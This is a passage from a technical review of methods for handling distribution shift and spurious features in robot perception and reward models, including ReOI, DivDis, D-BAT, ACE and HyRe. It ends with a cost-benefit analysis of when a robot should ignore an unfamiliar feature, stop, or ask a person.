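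Chen and colleagues' method, ReOI, first looks for objects that warp or disappear within a few predicted frames. It paints them out of the camera image and runs the world model again, so the model has only familiar things to predict. It puts the objects back into the predicted images at the right depth. If the arm appears to pass through the cooker, the checker rejects the movement. Chen and colleagues compared ReOI with the world model alone and with a method that rejects any prediction too far from the training data.

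| Method | Successes in 10 trials | Collisions in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 2 | 4 |
| Reject unfamiliar cases | 0 | 1 |
| ReOI | 7 | 1 |

The robot completed no tasks when it rejected everything unfamiliar. With ReOI it completed seven in ten trials and did not collide more often. The difference in successes is unlikely to be chance, but ten trials are too few to establish the difference between four collisions and one.

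The method handles only stationary objects and finds only those that the world model distorts, so it would probably miss a hot burner that looks like a cold one. The method also treats any contact with an unfamiliar object as unsafe. This rule suits a cooker on a table, but it doesn't help with changes such as new wall paint, where nobody can say in advance what a dangerous outcome would look like.

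### Keeping several hypotheses and asking

Camera images come with no list of candidate masks, so in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network to find rival explanations by itself. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and some unlabelled images from the new conditions. A cautious robot can easily collect the unlabelled images, since it can photograph a near cup in a blue room without touching it.

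The network has two or more output layers, called *heads*, which share the same features. Each head learns to predict the training labels. On the unlabelled images, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions, so that knowing one head's answer helps as little as possible in predicting the other's. If all four combinations of cup and wall are equally common in those images, a cup-only head and a wall-only head agree half the time and share no information. Two cup-only heads share one bit, but so do a cup-only head and its exact opposite, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement.

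A person then labels the images on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that best matches those labels. In the paper's example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognize the animal and the other the background, so labeling a single image of a cow in a desert shows which head is right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird images whose backgrounds always matched the bird in training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Letting a person choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because both members had learned very similar things. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that had 128 labels from the new conditions.

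These results depend heavily on the unlabelled images. If cup and wall match in 90% of them, a cup-only head and a wall-only head share about half a bit of information, so training pushes the heads away from the right pair. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models to disagree on as many unfamiliar images as possible. It therefore works best when the two features always conflict. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of matching and conflicting images departed from what each method assumes. The choice of network and pretraining could lower accuracy by another 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve it. They also note that asking for labels can't help if none of the hypotheses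 is right.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the mixture. Its method, ACE, finds the unlabelled images on which the heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there, leaving the other images alone. The designers need to supply only a minimum rate at which the features conflict. With this minimum set to 10%, ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true rate was 10%, averaged over six data sets. With a minimum of 50%, it did better than both at true rates of 50% or more but poorly below that. The scoring used the test labels to match heads to features, so it measures whether any head had learned the right hypothesis but not how hard it would be to choose that head.

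Setting the minimum too high could bring back the false alarms. Suppose the cup and wall features give different answers on 50 of 1,000 new images, but the designers set the minimum at 10%. Training then pushes the heads to disagree on 100 images, including 50 on which both features give the same answer. A robot that stopped at every disagreement would stop needlessly at those 50. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of heads to estimate uncertainty, as a cautious robot would need to do, but their main comparison measures accuracy.

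Another approach is meant to work without unlabelled images from the new conditions. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca (2025) uses an image generator to create new combinations of features, even though it was trained on images in which those features always appear together. Such a generator might produce an image of a near cup in a blue room from records of the two original rooms. The robot could use that image to find where its hypotheses disagree, but someone would still have to find out what reward the grasp earns.

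The methods above mostly end by choosing one head, which discards the remaining doubt. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and change their weights:

weight of a head ∝ exp(−its total loss on the new examples)

This has the same form as the update for the two masks. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, one example that the cup-only head alone gets right moves the odds in its favour from even to 2.7 to 1, and three such examples move them to 20 to 1. Without a limit on the loss per example, one mislabelled example could nearly eliminate the right head.

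Lee and colleagues applied HyRe to reward models that judge written answers. On a standard benchmark, a small model scored 88.4% without HyRe. With HyRe, it scored 86.5% given one example for each type of question, 88.5% given five, and 89.7% given ten, so HyRe can lower the score when there is very little evidence. HyRe brought no improvement on four data sets where the inputs had changed. They suspect that none of the heads had learned what those data required. This is discouraging for a robot in a new building, because that change is more like the ones in those four data sets than like a difference in people's tastes.

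### When each mistake is worse

Suppose that the robot meets a new wall colour. A grasp earns b if colour is irrelevant and does harm h if it matters, and standing still earns 0. If p is the probability that colour matters, ignoring it costs p × h on average and stopping costs (1 − p) × b in lost work. Ignoring colour is therefore better when

p < b / (b + h)

If the harm is as large as the benefit, the robot should ignore colour whenever p is below 50%. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, p has to be below 0.1%.

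In ten trials of the kitchen experiment, rejecting unfamiliar cases avoided three collisions but gave up two successes. If the collision rates are accurate, rejecting is better than not rejecting when a collision is more than two thirds as bad as a success is good. ReOI had more successes than either policy and no more collisions than either, so it is better than both however collisions and successes are weighted.

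Asking is worthwhile if it loses less reward than both the expected loss from ignoring colour and the expected loss from stopping. With p at 10% and a benefit of 1, the expected loss from ignoring colour is 0.1 if the harm is 1, so a question is worth at most 0.1. If the harm is 50, the expected loss is 5 from ignoring colour and 0.9 from stopping, so a question is worth up to 0.9. It is worth much more if the robot will meet the same colour a thousand times and can remember the answer.

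Treating an irrelevant feature as relevant is the worse mistake when errors do little harm and can be reversed, or when the feature changes often, since the robot loses work each time it does. It can also reduce safety, as when a car stops on a motorway because of an unusual billboard. Ignoring a relevant feature is worse when the harm is large or permanent, or when many robots share one mask, because they may all make the same mistake before anyone notices the first.

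The calculation needs a value for p, which can't be estimated from training data where cup and wall always match. Records of earlier changes can help. If 100 changes of wall colour have all been harmless, a standard 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one matters is about 3%. That is low enough to justify ignoring colour if the harm is less than about 30 times the benefit, which might be true of a broken cup but not of an injured person. The limit also assumes that the next change resembles the previous ones, so it doesn't apply to a wall that someone has painted red to mark a danger zone.
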